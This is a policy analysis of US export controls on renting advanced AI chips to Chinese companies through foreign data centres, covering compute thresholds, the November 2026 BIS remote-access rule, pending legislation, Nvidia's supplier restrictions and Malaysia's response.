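A provider cannot learn from these measurements what data a customer trained on, which model it is running or whether it carried out a required safety test. Finding out requires examining the customer's code and data, which providers promise not to do. This limit already matters for the November 2026 rule, which exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. The classifiers tested in 2026 separate training from inference, but not recommenders from language models,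 so a provider would have to rely largely on the customer's word.

Confidential computing might eventually fill the gap. Some chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can sign a statement about the software that ran there. A customer could use such statements to prove that it had run a particular test, or had not used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes putting meters for compute in the same protected area, which would give a regulator more confidence in the figures. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Confidential computing also makes inspection harder when a customer offers no proof, because providers sell it as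 a way to prevent even themselves from seeing the customer's data.

### Split orders, better algorithms and inference

A customer could spread a training run over several providers so that each sees only a part. Heim and colleagues replied that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold were just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to hide the next one, and few providers are big enough. This argument is weaker for modest advances, since a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations between two providers and keep each below 10^26. Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to watch both each customer's rate of use and its total. A developer would need more than forty unlinked data centres, each under the capacity line, to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

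*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic about training spread over many small sites. It finds that limiting internet speed would be impractical and that evaders seem to have the advantage over those trying to detect such training, though it calls for more research. Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist's more hopeful argument that split training runs are detectable if each provider can recognise training on its own chips. This approach depends on every provider cooperating, including those outside US law.

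As algorithms improve, developers can train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed threshold. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the figure regularly with industry, lowering it to keep pace or raising it if society became better at handling the risks. Faster chips also mean that smaller clusters reach the capacity line, which would take only about 380 chips if each had twice the H100's TPP.

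Egan and Heim's proposal did not cover inference, which now matters more because models can give better answers by using more compute on each question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become too similar for regulation to rely on the distinction. A capacity threshold avoids this problem by covering both. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests counting the tokens, or fragments of text, that a model processes for each request, much as cloud companies record usage for billing. A company that sells access to a model can do this easily, but a provider that rents out bare machines normally sees only how heavily its chips are being used.

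### Customers' privacy

Monitoring can reveal business secrets even if the provider never opens a customer's files. A sudden rise in chip-hours may show that a company has begun training a new model, and some cloud providers develop competing models. To limit the intrusion, Heim and colleagues propose that providers monitor only the largest customers, collect no code or data, and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also note that privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on information about companies.

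Foreign customers may still not trust the arrangement. European judges have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that governments would be tempted to misuse information about rival AI developers. For customers in allied countries, they suggest that providers report to the customer's own government, which could then share some information with the US government. This would do little to help enforce controls on Chinese customers, since the United States could hardly rely on the Chinese government to pass on the reports.

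## Deciding who may rent, and enforcing the decision abroad

Once a provider knows who a customer is and how much it uses, someone has to decide whether the customer may rent. The lightest option is monitored access, where the customer may rent but the provider reports on it and can cut it off. A government can also forbid providers to serve companies on a blacklist. It can require a licence, decided case by case, for every customer with a parent company in certain countries, or it can ban such customers. Since November 2026 the United States has required a licence for large rentals abroad, but it is not yet clear how often officials will grant one.

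### The argument over a ban

Egan and Heim favoured monitored access for most Chinese customers. They argued that a ban would remove the power to meter and end rentals, and would push customers towards rival providers or Chinese hardware.

Their opponents argue that a control on sales achieves little if it ignores rentals, because a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained in June 2026 of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". He was introducing the Cloud Security Act with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China. Their bill, however, proposed only a mild form of monitored access, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

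Moolenaar later welcomed the November rule on remote access, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced US chips were "simply not for sale" to China. That is true of the newest chips, but since January BIS has considered applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, under a policy that also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). Treating rentals like sales therefore no longer has to mean banning them.

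Events since 2023 support parts of both arguments. Providers made little use of their power to meter and cut off Chinese customers, because no US rule required it and the January 2024 proposal stalled. Much of the known business went to Megaspeed, which the proposal would not have covered. This record counts against relying on monitored access without a rule that reaches foreign providers, though it is not a fair test of monitored access itself, which nobody put into practice. Egan and Heim's comparison with sales has held up better. If US prosecutors are right about the servers smuggled through South-East Asia, those machines are now in China and no foreign provider can switch them off.

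The prediction that a ban would drive customers elsewhere is harder to judge. A ban on US cloud companies alone would have sent Chinese customers to firms like Megaspeed, which they were already using. But those firms ran Nvidia chips, so a control tied to the chips can cover them. China also promoted its own chips even without a cloud ban. In late 2025 Beijing barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Yet a year later Chinese developers were still hurrying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that domestic chips could not fully replace them. As long as that remains true, restricting rentals should slow these developers and give them another reason to buy Chinese chips.

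Nvidia's position is close to Egan and Heim's second argument. The company said, "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide". Nvidia profits from every data centre that uses its chips, so its view deserves somewhat less weight, but the risk of losing customers to a foreign supplier is real.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule came from higher in the government than most export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applied immediately, but the public could still comment until 19 January 2027.

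Its main provision requires a licence for the chips rather than for the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" compute (above 12,000,000 TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The rule covers data centres in any foreign country and includes access through a reseller. Morrison Foerster notes that it lacks the common exemption in US export rules for foreign products in which US components make up a small share of the value, so a foreign server containing a controlled US chip is still covered.

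The requirement also covers changes of use after export. Suppose a data centre in Johor buys 4,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks, loses them as customers a year later and offers to rent the machines to a company in Shanghai. The chips stay in Johor, but US export rules treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence before it gives the Shanghai company access. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

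The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case, which gives its officials a great deal of discretion. They could approve a rental on condition that the provider caps the customer's use and reports on it, which would be close to what Egan and Heim wanted. They could also refuse nearly everyone, which would turn the licence requirement into a ban on large rentals. The rule's preamble suggests that BIS will lean towards refusing rentals for training, since it describes the rule's purpose as undermining the ability of companies from these countries to train advanced models on US chips.

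Data centres that were already providing significant compute to such companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 29 days after public comments close, so operators may have to comply before they learn whether BIS will change the rule.

Commercial recommender systems are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese online retailer can therefore rent any number of chips in Johor to choose which products to show its shoppers. If the retailer starts training a language model on the same machines, the exemption no longer applies and the data centre's operator needs a licence, though the operator may not notice the change.

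Chip exporters and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or Country Group D:5. This duty is broader than the licence requirement. If a Chinese fund owns a tenth of a Singapore start-up, the data centre should find out about the fund, but that stake alone does not make a licence necessary if the start-up's headquarters and ultimate parent are outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Because the licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, the duty to ask also makes it harder for suppliers to avoid the requirement by staying ignorant.

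### A second licence for five countries

A separate provision now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, as long as the supplier reports the transaction.

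The country licence lets officials examine a buyer before chips reach a place from which smugglers might move them on. The end-use licence deals with customers who log in from abroad. The table shows how the two licences combine when a data centre orders new chips and will rent more than the threshold amount to a single customer.

| Data centre | Main customer | End-use licence needed? | Country licence needed? |
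|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Shanghai company | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No | Yes |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | Shanghai company | Yes | No, but the supplier must report |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No | No, but the supplier must report |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | Shanghai company | Yes | No |

The exemption gives US cloud companies an advantage in the five countries. A Malaysian competitor with the same customers has to wait for a licence that Amazon or Microsoft does not need. One argument for the difference is security, since US officials can more easily investigate and punish a company at home. The exemption also serves the administration's commercial aim of spreading American technology, and Malaysian operators may well see it as protection for their rivals.

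### Legal doubts

Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's 2009 opinion that providing computing power is not an export, but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. The new requirement does not cover rentals below the threshold, and apparently does not cover rentals of chips inside the United States either. If an American supplier delivers a chip to a data centre in Virginia and a Chinese company in Shanghai rents it, the chip never leaves the country, so the rental does not cause an export, re-export or foreign transfer.

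The treatment of past rentals is more contentious. According to Morrison Foerster, several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access are "contestable". Wiley says US export controls did not bar such access before November 2026. If BIS tried to penalise a company for an earlier rental, the company could argue that it had relied on the bureau's own published opinions.

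A related difficulty arises when an existing service continues unchanged. If an operator switches its machines from serving Malaysian banks to serving a Shanghai company, the change of use is a transfer that BIS can license. If the operator has served the same Shanghai company since 2025, there is no change of use, and it is unclear which transaction needs a licence. This may be why the rule contains a threat of "future export restrictions" instead of declaring the continued service illegal. The threat could still be effective, because an operator that wants newer chips will need BIS's goodwill.

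### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove much of this uncertainty. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the export rules, to let the Commerce Department control remote access to controlled items as it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a commentary on that month's chip policy by the data-centre company Introl.

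With such a power, the department could regulate rentals in Virginia as well as Johor, and it could act on an existing service without first finding a transfer of chips. The act would not ban anything by itself, since officials would still have to write the rules and decide whom to license. But the statutory power would remain available to later administrations even if a particular rule were dropped. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, and a later administration could drop the November 2026 rule as easily.

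The bill's reach depends heavily on how the Senate defines a cloud service. A definition limited to infrastructure as a service would miss a developer that trains its model through a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies only data and settings. A very broad definition could cover a Chinese company's use of an ordinary chatbot or office program that runs on controlled chips. The November rule's capacity threshold excludes most such small uses, but a statute that grants a general power need not include one.

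The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. The rule may have made the bill seem less urgent, since the largest rentals abroad now need a licence anyway. Supporters can argue that a clear statutory power would be more valuable if BIS's reasoning were challenged in court.

### Enforcement through suppliers

Nvidia can limit rentals without a new law, because most providers of advanced AI computing depend on its chips. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had told its data-centre customers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan's summary attributes the story to five people familiar with the matter. They said Nvidia had passed on the requirement verbally and applied it only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала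 дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), the requirement covers customers worldwide, and Nvidia's sales and regional teams monitor compliance.

Nvidia's requirement limits the Chinese share of a provider's business, while BIS's threshold is based on capacity. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and satisfy Nvidia, although that is more than sixty times BIS's threshold. A small firm that rented all of its 700 chips to Chinese customers would break Nvidia's requirement but stay below the threshold. Nvidia's requirement makes providers less dependent on Chinese demand, but it does little to stop a Chinese developer from renting a large cluster from a big provider. The requirement is also unwritten, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify, and Nvidia loses sales by enforcing it strictly.

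Refusing to supply a provider is simpler. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, about seventeen months before BIS placed Megaspeed on the Entity List. A refusal stops a provider from adding chips or replacing them with newer ones, but the chips it already has can go on serving Chinese customers for years. Suppliers are therefore most useful to regulators while a provider is still growing.

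### Enforcement through host governments

BIS depends on host governments to inspect data centres abroad, and Malaysia began to respond before the US rule appeared. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the government was considering a law to let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Monitoring under such a law could provide the evidence that BIS cannot gather itself.

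After Washington announced the rule, Johari told operators to comply with it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he also planned to ask US officials how licensing would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties. Malaysia would then inform all 117 approved data-centre projects. Johari said his government had received no evidence of tenants illegally trading or re-exporting chips, and wanted names and shipping documents before accusing anyone. This is a reasonable standard for smuggling, but shipping documents don't help with rentals, where the relevant evidence is in contracts, ownership records and usage logs.

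On 24 November, Malaysia advised against dealing with Megaspeed and the six other blacklisted companies. The advice was not binding, but it was broader than the US listing, which restricts what suppliers may send to those companies but does not by itself forbid landlords from housing their servers.

Malaysia has much to lose from a dispute with the United States or China. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor, at about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each contributed about RM38 billion. BIS has also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules.

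Investors had begun to react within days. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that investors had not pulled out but had become more selective, and that projects heavily dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously, predicted that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". But he also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, expecting to profit even if they later paid penalties for not using it, so some of that capacity might never have opened whatever the rules. Data centres that serve social media and online shopping face less risk, and the exemption for recommender systems should help them.

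Inspection would also be a large task. Johari put the maximum power demand of Malaysia's data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. A cluster of some 760 H100s, enough to reach the US threshold, draws about one megawatt before cooling. Inspectors would need operators' customer records and some way of checking them against the machines, because they could not find such a cluster by looking for unusually large buildings.
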